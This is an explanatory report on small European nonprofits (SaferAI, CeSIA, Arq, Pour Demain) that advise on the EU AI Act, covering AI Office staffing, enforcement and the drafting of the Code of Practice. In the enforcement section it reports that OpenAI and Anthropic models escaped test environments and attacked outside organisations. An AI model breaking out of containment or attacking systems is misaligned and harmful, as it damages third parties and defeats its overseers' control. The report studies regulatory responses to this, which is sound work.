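# European nonprofits that employ technical AI governance staff

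## What the EU AI Act requires and why its regulator needs outside technical help

A few European nonprofits and research groups supply technical knowledge to the people who write and enforce the EU's rules on advanced AI. SaferAI and CeSIA work from Paris, and the Centre for Future Generations, Arq and Pour Demain work from Brussels. Their AI work mostly concerns the EU AI Act of 2024, particularly its rules for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build large AI models.

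Technical AI governance is technical work, such as risk modelling, evaluation and standards drafting, that helps people make or enforce rules on AI. A risk model describes the steps that lead from a model's capability to a harm, sometimes with probabilities. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. One example of technical AI governance is designing the template for reporting a model's risks, which the European Commission set out to buy in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

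Policy advocacy tries to persuade the people in charge. In autumn 2026, CeSIA, Pour Demain and a third nonprofit, The Future Society, urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the Act in full (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Research on making models safe changes the model itself. For example, an engineer might look for a better way to train it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The same organisation can do all of this, so its name on a document is little help in telling which kind of work it is. It usually helps to ask who will use the result. A regulator fills in the template, a head of government reads the letter, and a developer's engineers apply the training method.

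### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model. Article 53 requires every company that provides one to keep technical documentation and give it to the regulator on request, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The company must also inform the firms that build products on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

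Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. According to the European Commission's summary, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), covers chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and threats to fundamental rights.

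A lawyer can check whether a copyright policy exists. But anyone checking whether a company has done enough to find out if its model can help someone make a pathogen has to understand the test, and preferably be able to rerun it.

The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Article 89 allows it to monitor whether they comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its stronger powers build on one another. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel (a group of independent experts) raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access that may extend to the source code. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to comply, add safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw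 or recall the model. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Providers that don't comply face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet.

### The Code of Practice and harmonised standards

The Act's articles are short and general. The Code of Practice, which thirteen appointed experts drafted, is voluntary and gives providers one detailed way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter. A company that signs up to it writes a framework with tiers of risk, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached, and forecasts when they will reach it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's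 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The company then builds scenarios for each risk, runs evaluations, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides, with a safety margin, whether to go ahead. It sends the AI Office a report before release. The Code still leaves much open. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a score or a matrix of likelihood against severity, so two companies can follow the same measure and produce documents that only a specialist could compare. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta refused to sign. Firms outside the Code can expect more information requests, according to Christoph, who cites the Commission's guidelines.

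A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for AI, and they are late. Companies were to follow the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, and its recitals give the late standards as one reason, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

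### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code appeared in July 2025. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm dealt with the AI Office on behalf of providers. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, independent external testing, and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their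 training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the regulator.

The next requests followed several accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, convened the Scientific Panel on 9 October, and the AI Office then questioned both companies about the incidents, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. On 6 November the AI Office also asked how many incidents there had been and which of them had occurred in Europe.

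Virkkunen explained the extra questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission had no overall picture, had learnt of some cases from the press, and believed that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A regulator in this position depends on what companies notice and choose to write down. Her account is probably better evidence of a technical gap than any headcount.

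Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that in December 2026 the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both firms that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. By that account, the AI Office had used only its mildest formal power and had not yet evaluated the firms' models, ordered changes or imposed fines.

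It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The law generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have contested the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Either way, somebody would have to reconstruct what the agents did and say what a competent developer should have foreseen.

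### Staff and the work they face

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen gave these numbers in a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press counts of the unit from the days before enforcement began are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gives 37. AP reported an additional 38 people, but given the other two counts, it may well have mistaken the existing unit for a new one.

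In May 2024, the Commission announced that the AI Office as a whole would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer reported that the office had a little over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year.

For each company whose models carry systemic risk, the safety unit has to read the framework, the model reports and the incident reports, and judge the tests behind them. The Commission has singled out four grave threats, according to Politico as cited by tportal: loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with a chemical, biological or nuclear attack. Forty people spread evenly over these would come to ten for each, including managers. The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office oversight of AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and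 of those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq. National authorities are unlikely to lend many experts. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical staff to better-paying technology companies, the Future of Life Institute reported.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, by its own count, reported in Transformer. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The institute has no AI law to enforce, yet it had about twice as many technical staff as the EU's safety unit has staff in total. This ratio is rough because the staff numbers date from different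 years and count different things.

Transformer attributes the difference to the two bodies' hiring terms. AI Office jobs paid between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Candidates must be EU citizens and wait months for an answer, and some take other jobs in the meantime. The British institute can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025.

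Senior posts also stayed empty for a long time. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel, who both worked at the Centre for Future Generations, complained in 2024 that after more than 100 days the AI Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. They argued that existing officials were unlikely to include anyone of the right calibre. The safety unit had no permanent head until January 2026, when the Commission named Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal. Mätzler reports that a lead scientific adviser has since joined too.

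Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff. A report by Pour Demain recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated the figure of 160 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (September 2026). The groups behind such appeals supply the expertise they want the AI Office to hire. It is unclear whether they would benefit from this hiring, because a regulator with 160 specialists might need them less.

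The proposals have had little visible effect. In June 2026 the Commission planned to give its digital department more staff for the AI Act through a yearly transfer of about 330 officials to overstretched departments, according to RIA Novosti's *ЕК увеличит штат в гендиректорате по оборонной промышленности, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Politico article. The summary gives no figure for the AI Office. Forkast, a website of doubtful reliability, mentions a call for about 40 contract staff with a deadline of 8 September. If that is right, it would be the largest step so far, though the call also covered lawyers and operations staff. Neither plan promises close to 160 supervisors, and in late September the New York Times still counted about 40 people in the safety unit. Uuk reports that around the same time Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

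### How outside groups contribute

Outside groups can help with this work at several points. They could comment on the Code of Practice while the appointed experts were drafting it, and influence what providers have to measure and report. They can also send experts to the committees that draft standards. That work takes years, but it may produce a standard that gives providers who follow it a presumption of compliance.

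The third channel is paid work for the regulator. A recital of the Act provides for independent experts to carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf (SpringLex, 2024). The Commission has backed this with a €9.08 million tender, in six separately awarded lots, for risk modelling workshops, evaluation tools and the software to run them.

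## The organisations, their origins and their size

These nonprofits are young and small. The founders of SaferAI and CeSIA, both in Paris, came from EffiSciences, a French organisation that ran courses in responsible AI. Arq, in Brussels, split off from the Centre for Future Generations in 2026. Pour Demain works in Brussels and Switzerland and has a second programme on development aid. Most SaferAI staff whose roles are public do technical work. CeSIA does some technical work, and the Brussels groups mainly employ policy researchers and people who deal with officials.

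### SaferAI

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. He had already co-founded EffiSciences, where he developed courses that trained hundreds of people in France and elsewhere in Europe, according to his OECD profile. SaferAI works on risk management, meaning how AI companies should identify the harm their models could do, estimate how likely it is, and decide how much risk to accept. It also publishes ratings of how well the leading companies do this.

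Campos no longer runs the organisation. He was still chief executive in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website. Henry Papadatos became executive director that November after fourteen months as managing director, according to Stackforce's *Henry Papadatos*. That page copies his career profile, so it is weak evidence for the exact month. The change itself is well supported, because *Inside SaferAI*, the announcement of a 2026 event, also names Papadatos as executive director, and the OECD lists Campos as founder and board member.

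The senior staff each have their own subject. Malcolm Murray is head of research, according to Trends Group's *Malcolm Murray*. Jakub Kryś, a research scientist, works on a method for estimating real-world harm from evidence of what a model can do. James Gealy leads the work on standards. He co-leads JTC 21's project for a European standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits an international specification on benchmarking and red-teaming large language models (red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Chloé Touzet is policy lead and handles relations with officials and other outside parties, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Chloé Touzet*.

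Papadatos also does research. He created the company ratings and works on risk models for cyberattacks, so four of these five people do technical AI governance. SaferAI has at least five staff in total, and in 2026 it was also recruiting a standards researcher, a governance researcher and a research engineer.

### CeSIA

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) was founded in March 2024. Its co-founder and executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had led the AI safety unit at EffiSciences since 2022, according to his CV. Much of CeSIA's early work continued what he was already doing. He had created ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in technical AI safety, and taught an accredited course at two of the écoles normales supérieures, which are among France's most selective universities. ML4Good later became a separate organisation with its own director.

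CeSIA launched with four areas of work: university teaching, AI governance, technical research and public outreach. In a post written around the end of 2024, it reported eight employees, three freelancers and "numerous volunteers", but did not say how many of the eight worked full time. In his 2026 CV, Segerie puts the team at seven. Both figures come from the organisation itself and may not count the same people, but they give no sign of growth during a period when the Code of Practice appeared and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

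By early 2026 CeSIA had reorganised its work into three tracks, which Segerie calls France, Europe and International. The French track covers national AI policy and the G7, the European track covers putting the AI Act into practice, and the international track is a campaign for "red lines", meaning binding limits on the most dangerous uses and kinds of AI. None of the three is a research programme. CeSIA had warned at launch that it might narrow its focus, because four areas were a lot for a team of its size.

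CeSIA's main technical project at launch was BELLS, a benchmark that tests the software used to monitor a language model rather than the model itself. The main contributor was Diego Dorn, whom CeSIA thanked as a collaborator, separately from its core team. So an organisation with a technical product doesn't necessarily employ technical staff. In May 2026, CeSIA advertised in *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* for a head of policy analysis, a communications lead and an operations associate, none of which appears to be a technical research post. However, Segerie says that CeSIA belongs to a consortium that will work for the AI Office on harmful manipulation until 2028, with a focus on risk modelling. It will need at least some technical people for that.

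The two Paris groups have stayed close. Campos was one of CeSIA's advisers at launch, along with Claire Boine of Successif and Fabien Roger of Anthropic. The board included Alix Pham of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Jonathan Claybrough of the European Network for AI Safety, and Milo Rignell of LightOn, a French AI company. It was natural for a new group to ask people at AI companies for advice, but any remaining ties matter more now that CeSIA works for the body that regulates Anthropic.

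### The Centre for Future Generations and the creation of Arq

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a Brussels think tank that covers AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. It was already active in November 2022, when Max Reddel joined as an AI researcher, according to CFG's *Announcing*, which named him head of its AI programme. Thomas Lingard, who had spent 25 years in advocacy and public policy, became chief executive in March 2025.

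Under Reddel the AI team grew to eight people, including one senior fellow. The Centre listed them on an undated page, *Advanced AI*, which appears to predate the split. Three had "policy" in their job titles. The others were mostly researchers, including Daan Juijn, whose title, which mentioned "computational governance", was the closest on the list to technical work.

The team mostly produced long policy reports. Five of the eight wrote *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for a large public research institution modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Four of them and seven others wrote *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which argues that Europe needs a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Centre published that report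 with RAND, an American research organisation.

The Centre's board then decided to move the whole AI portfolio into a new foundation, Arq, led by Reddel. The announcement, Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, is undated. The move probably happened in the first half of 2026, because Reddel and three colleagues still listed the Centre as their employer in the December 2025 report and Arq was recruiting by the end of May 2026.

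The Centre gave two reasons for making Arq a separate organisation: preparing for AGI had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream one in the European institutions, and a field changing so fast needed an organisation of its own. Arq would be financially and operationally independent of the Centre. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains why a larger programme inside the Centre would not have been enough. An independent foundation can raise its own money and set its own priorities, which may have mattered as much as how fast the field was changing.

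The announcement names only Reddel, but at least three others on the old list also moved to Arq. Juijn became its director of research and Alex Petropoulos its chief of staff, according to an event notice from the Brussels AGI Collective, which organises talks on advanced AI. *Future-Proofing Europe*, from the same group, reports that David Janků had also moved by June 2026. Arq also had a director of operations and was hiring an operations associate and an events associate, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site whose summaries are AI-generated. Arq therefore had at least five people and two vacancies in mid-2026.

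Arq is a think tank that prepares Europe for "transformative AI" (Juijn and van Baarsen, *About*). By October 2026 it was active in the Netherlands as well as in Brussels, according to Boekestijn's Dutch newsletter article *Wat gebeurt er als Europa de snelheid, schaal en impact van AI* (2026). Boekestijn describes Arq's subjects as the strategic effects of advanced AI and Europe's need for its own digital infrastructure.

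Juijn and Petropoulos also co-wrote *Europe 2031* (2026), a fictional scenario in which Europe responds too slowly to AI and loses most of its influence. They and their co-authors wrote it in a personal capacity, mostly in their free time, and Arq paid for expenses such as the website and professional translation. None of this work involves testing models or drafting standards, so Arq is better described as a strategy and policy group whose staff know the technology well.

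The Centre for Future Generations said that it would continue working on AI alongside its other technologies, and that Luka Ignac had become interim director for advanced AI. He works on how AI and world politics together affect governance, security and defence policy, and international cooperation. The Centre also kept the AI Preparedness Report, which has twenty policy options meant to work in five different futures, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement. Its lead author, David Janků, was already at Arq when he presented it in Brussels that June. The Centre's remaining AI work is therefore policy work, and Ignac's interim title suggests that the Centre had not yet decided what the programme would become.

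### Pour Demain

Pour Demain consists of three legal entities, in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany, according to its advert for a *(Senior) Operations Specialist* (March 2026), and its staff can work from Bern, Zurich, Berlin or Brussels. It also has a programme that tries to direct development aid to the most cost-effective projects in global health and poverty relief.

In March 2026 Pour Demain expected to grow to more than 15 staff across all three countries, both programmes and operations. When it advertised for an *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead* in January, its AI team had only four to five people in Brussels and Switzerland, plus consultants.

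Jimmy Farrell leads Pour Demain's work on EU AI policy, according to his OECD profile. An executive lead runs the whole organisation, although it says the person doing the work makes about 90 percent of decisions.

Pour Demain's AI work has become more specialised. In *Advocate for safe Artificial Intelligence in the EU* (2024), it sought one person to help lead EU policy on issues from enforcement of the AI Act to technical standards. By August 2026, in *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety*, it was offering separate policy and research tracks under the name Pour Demain Europe. The policy track would involve meeting the AI Office, the Commission and the Parliament, and writing proposals for them. Research would cover standards, evaluation methods and "glass-box" access, which lets outside testers look inside a model, whereas black-box testing shows them only its answers.

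This would clearly be technical AI governance. But Pour Demain advertised two possible versions of the post and could have filled it with a policy specialist. Its known staff work mainly on policy.

### Other groups

Two larger organisations do similar work from Brussels or with staff across Europe. One is The Future Society, an American nonprofit with a European team. In August 2026 it was hiring at three levels of seniority for people who could work anywhere in Europe, preferably in Brussels. *AI Governance Roles, European Team (Analyst / Associate / Senior Associate)* (2026) lists eleven professional backgrounds it wanted. Two of them, AI evaluations and verification technology (ways of checking that a company or country keeps to an agreement), are plainly technical. The rest include law, diplomacy, trade policy and emergency preparedness. The work consists of advice, advocacy, international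 coordination and policy research.

The Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the EU AI Act newsletter, dates from 2014. The institute says that in November 2025 it had more than 25 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, and offices in California, Washington, London and Brussels. The EU team is presumably a small part of that staff. For a post on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, the institute required a master's degree in law or a related subject and treated an understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do only as an advantage. A lawyer in that post could be very useful to the AI Office but would not be doing technical AI governance.

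The KIRA Center, an independent think tank, has a European AI policy lead, Philip Fox, who advises European governments and co-wrote *Europe 2031*, according to AIDAQ's *Dr Philip Fox*. Segerie names the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab as one of the places where former participants in ML4Good, a training programme that came out of EffiSciences, now work, along with the AI Office and the French AI company Mistral. If he is right, the programme has supplied staff to the regulator, to a company it supervises and to the groups that advise on the rules.

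### Headcounts compared

In the table, technical staff are people who work on risk models, evaluations or standards. "Own figure" marks a count that the organisation or its director supplied. The other counts are minimums based on people and posts listed in profiles, event notices and job adverts, so the true numbers are probably higher.

| Organisation | Seat | Headcount and date | Technical staff | Main product |
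|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Paris | At least 5, around 2026 | At least 4 | Company ratings and risk models |
| CeSIA | Paris | 8 employees, end of 2024 (own figure); 7 people, early 2026 (own figure) | At least 1, the director | BELLS benchmark and the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook |
| Centre for Future Generations, AI work only | Brussels | 8 before the split (own figure, undated); at least 1 after it | None identified | AI Preparedness Report |
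| Arq | Brussels | At least 5, mid-2026 | None identified | Strategy reports, most of them begun at the Centre |
| Pour Demain, AI team only | Brussels and Switzerland | 4–5 plus consultants, January 2026 (own figure) | None identified; research track advertised in August 2026 | Policy proposals on the Code of Practice and the AI Office |
| The Future Society | United States and Europe | No figure | No figure | Policy advice and advocacy |
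| Future of Life Institute | Offices in California, Washington, London and Brussels | More than 25 worldwide, November 2025 (own figure) | No figure | AI Safety Index and EU AI Act newsletter |

By the latest counts, the five smaller groups have a total of 22 or 23 people working on AI, about five of whom clearly do technical work. Even if the true numbers were twice as high, the groups combined would have roughly as many people as the AI Office's safety unit, which had about 40 in 2026.

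These groups can put one well-informed person in the right place, such as a standards committee or a consultation on a particular measure, but they can't make up for the AI Office's staff shortage by working alongside it on every file.

### How small teams work

In a team of five to eight people, one person often handles a whole subject. At SaferAI, Gealy leads the standards work and Touzet the policy work. At the Centre for Future Generations, one person leads each of AI, biotechnology and neurotechnology. Decisions are quick and officials know whom to call, but when someone leaves, the organisation may lose both its contacts and its knowledge of the subject. SaferAI is somewhat protected against this in standards, since Campos has also served as a technical expert on the European and international committees. Most of the other groups have no obvious second person to take over a subject.

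The groups also depend heavily on their founders and directors. Segerie runs CeSIA, oversees its textbook, teaches its university course, helps to lead the red lines campaign, advises the OECD and lists himself as an evaluator for the AI Office. These jobs support one another, since he finds future staff through teaching and his technical work gives him credibility with officials. But if he were ill for a long time or took a new job, all of them would be affected at once.

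In SaferAI's early years, Campos drew no salary and lived on other grants, according to the funding platform Manifund. The leadership planned to use part of its next $300,000 in funding to put him on the payroll.

SaferAI has since changed its leader without breaking up. Papadatos had been managing director for more than a year before he took over, and Campos stayed on the board. At the Centre for Future Generations, Reddel's departure was part of a planned split, and at least half of the listed AI team is now at Arq. The work continued, but the Centre had to start again with an interim director. An institution that had relied on the Centre for advice on AI would have had to go to Arq to keep working with the same people.

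The groups supplement their permanent staff with freelancers, consultants and fellows, usually for a limited period. CeSIA launched with eight employees and three freelancers, and by 2026 its head of policy analysis was to manage a team of analysts and fellows. Pour Demain uses consultants. SaferAI planned to use more part-time senior staff and advisers, and to set up a pool of research assistants who could join projects as needed. Such arrangements are a sensible way to get rare skills without paying for them all year, and they let a group shrink again when a grant ends.

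Short-term staffing suits some kinds of work better than others. A freelancer can build a benchmark in a few months and hand it over, but a European standard takes years of meetings, and CeSIA's work for the AI Office runs until 2028, longer than most fellowships last. Someone on these longer projects has to remember why the committee rejected an earlier draft or how the team arrived at an estimate, and that is hard when the people who did the work have left.

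Some people also have links to more than one organisation. Campos founded one Paris group and advised the other. *Europe 2031*, which two people from Arq co-wrote, thanks Papadatos for feedback and Touzet for making the scenario more realistic. Such contacts improve the work, because few people in Europe know both the technology and the institutions. But because of these contacts, officials should not count each group's view as a separate opinion when several sign the same letter or recommend the same number of staff for the AI Office.

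## What the groups contributed to the Code of Practice

Pour Demain and CeSIA both say they shaped the Code of Practice. SaferAI's founder claims only that the Code improved on a framework SaferAI had published. The drafts are public, so anyone can check which clauses changed and when, but it is much harder to find out whose comments led to the changes.

### The drafting process

The AI Office began with a consultation that closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. It then chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, according to Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright and three others with the risks of the most capable models. The nine leaders of those three groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter. SaferAI, CeSIA, the Centre for Future Generations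 and Pour Demain had nobody among the thirteen. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, came from GovAI, a British nonprofit that does similar research, as Campos mentioned in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), a talk on the finished text.

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by the same chairs, appeared on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the American think tank CSIS. Participants had two weeks to comment. The feedback form, *Provide your feedback to the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), had two types of question on every section, measure and sub-measure, one of them an opinion rating. The chairs received 354 responses.

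The second draft followed on 19 December, according to ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general-purpose AI*, with comments due by 15 January. The third came out on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and its survey closed on 30 March, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nonprofits had 60 days to comment across the three rounds, including Christmas. The final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

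A small technical group could probably contribute most by answering the "open questions" that the chairs had included throughout the first draft, such as what makes a third-party evaluator suitable, how deep its access to a model should go, and what counts as a serious incident. A team of seven or eight people could answer one of these well in two weeks, but would have struggled to address all 22 measures properly.

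The second draft contained 21 commitments, many of them with numerical targets known as key performance indicators. One target was that 80 percent of the evaluations a company relied on for its highest tier of risk should be state of the art. To comment usefully on this target, a commenter had to know how to count such evaluations and whether a company could game the number. The chairs then dropped all the indicators from *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told participants not to expect them in the final version, so detailed advice on particular targets lost its value.

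Participants could also speak at working group meetings. Some took part as individuals. Charles Martinet, for example, was an independent expert in the process before he became CeSIA's head of policy, according to his OECD profile. Pour Demain says it also coordinated the AI safety groups on technical and political questions at key moments.

Dastra, a company that sells compliance software, puts the total at 1,600 written submissions and more than 40 workshops. If its count covers the same things as the chairs' count, about 800 submissions arrived after the first draft's survey. A single nonprofit's comments were a tiny share of this, but they may have had more influence than their number suggests because, as Campos pointed out, few people know much about risk management for the most advanced AI.

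### The risk management sequence

The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), sets out a cycle that a company has to complete before it releases a model. Artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the measures, and SaferAI's Henry Papadatos explains them in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The steps are as follows:

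1. **Identify.** The company lists the systemic risks its model could pose and writes scenarios for them. The list must always include the four threats that the Commission has singled out, such as loss of control and manipulation.
2. **Analyse.** It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as forecasts and studies of past incidents. It also evaluates the model, builds a risk model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
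3. **Decide.** It compares the result with tiers that it fixed in advance. The safety margin has to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, for tests that missed part of what the model can do, and for users who get round the safeguards.
4. **Mitigate.** If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it, and then goes back to the first step.
5. **Report.** Besides the report on each model, the AI Office receives the company's overall framework, unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming it.

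The company has to repeat the cycle if its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold, or if people start to use the model in a substantially different way. It also reviews its framework at least once a year.

Much of this was already common among the leading companies, but Campos and Papadatos both saw real changes in the first two steps. Companies had previously chosen which risks to cover. According to Papadatos, in July 2025 Anthropic's policy did not deal with manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control. Campos said companies almost never described the scenarios they worried about, so outsiders could not tell whether a threshold made sense. The estimates were newer still. A company might now have to write, for example, that the chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people is between 1 and 10 percent. No company published such figures, and Campos doubted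 they would appear in the public summaries of the reports, but the AI Office would see them.

### SaferAI's framework and the Code

SaferAI published a risk management framework in early 2025. Campos said it was an attempt to combine frontier AI companies' practices with established risk management, and that the Code had since "largely improved upon" it. SaferAI had also helped G42, an AI company, write a framework, so it knew the company's perspective on such documents.

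Campos described the Code in much the same terms as SaferAI's work, as an adaptation to AI of the loop that the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries use. The largest difference is that companies can ignore a nonprofit's framework, but a company that signs the Code has to show the AI Office the results.

SaferAI's framework was probably not the source of this loop, because it came out after the Code's November and December 2024 drafts. The November draft, which was the first, already had companies identify risks, analyse the pathways to harm and their probability, collect evidence, plan mitigations and decide whether to go ahead. The December draft separated identification, analysis and evaluation more clearly. The chairs explained that they wanted to stay close to "existing standards in risk management".

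SaferAI may still have influenced the details. Papadatos gave feedback during the public process, and the treatment of risk modelling, one of SaferAI's specialities, changed in a direction SaferAI would have liked. The first draft's measure on risk analysis did not use the term. The second draft listed risk modelling as an example of a suitable method, and the final text has a separate measure for it, followed by one on estimating the risk. SaferAI had published its framework before this last change.

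But Campos also said that industries with very different hazards tend to arrive at the same steps. Two teams that start from this tradition will write similar documents even if neither reads the other's, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

Papadatos also listed gaps in the Code. He wanted regulators eventually to set explicit limits on acceptable risk, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by allowing less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. The Code lets companies set their own limits, which he accepted as hard to avoid while the field is so young. He objected that the Code leaves out models used only inside a company, because the Act covers only models on the EU market. The second draft had required an assessment before a company deployed a model "internally or externally", so the final text seems to have moved away from what SaferAI wanted.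 The question of internal use came up again in 2026, when models escaped during companies' own tests.

### Access for outside evaluators

Pour Demain says in its August 2026 job advert that it shaped "key elements" of the Code, including outside evaluators' access "beyond black-box testing". This is the easiest of the three groups' claims to trace through the drafts, because Pour Demain published what it wanted from the Code.

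One proposal, a policy brief summarised in OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, argued that black-box tests are not enough and that evaluators should combine them with two other methods. In "de facto white-box" testing, they study a model's inner workings without holding a copy of it. In "outside-the-box" evaluation, they use information about how the company built it. The brief cited OpenMined's work with the British government as an example of how to do this securely, so OpenMined had a reason to welcome the brief. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) made the case at greater length, arguing that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks.

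The table shows the clause in each of the four texts. Grey-box access lets an evaluator see part of a model's inner workings, and white-box access all of them.

| Text | Outside evaluation before release | Access for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Companies ensure "sufficient" independent expert testing | Enough time, model access and computing budget |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Companies use outside assessors if they can't show that the model adds no risk beyond those already on the market, or if they lack the expertise themselves | The same plus engineering support; companies work towards grey- and white-box access for more evaluators, weighed against security |
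| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside assessment stays in the text, over industry objections | Emphasis on grey- and white-box access |
| Final text, July 2025 | Companies use independent outside evaluators as well as their own, with two exemptions | "Appropriate" access |

The exemptions in the final text apply if a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

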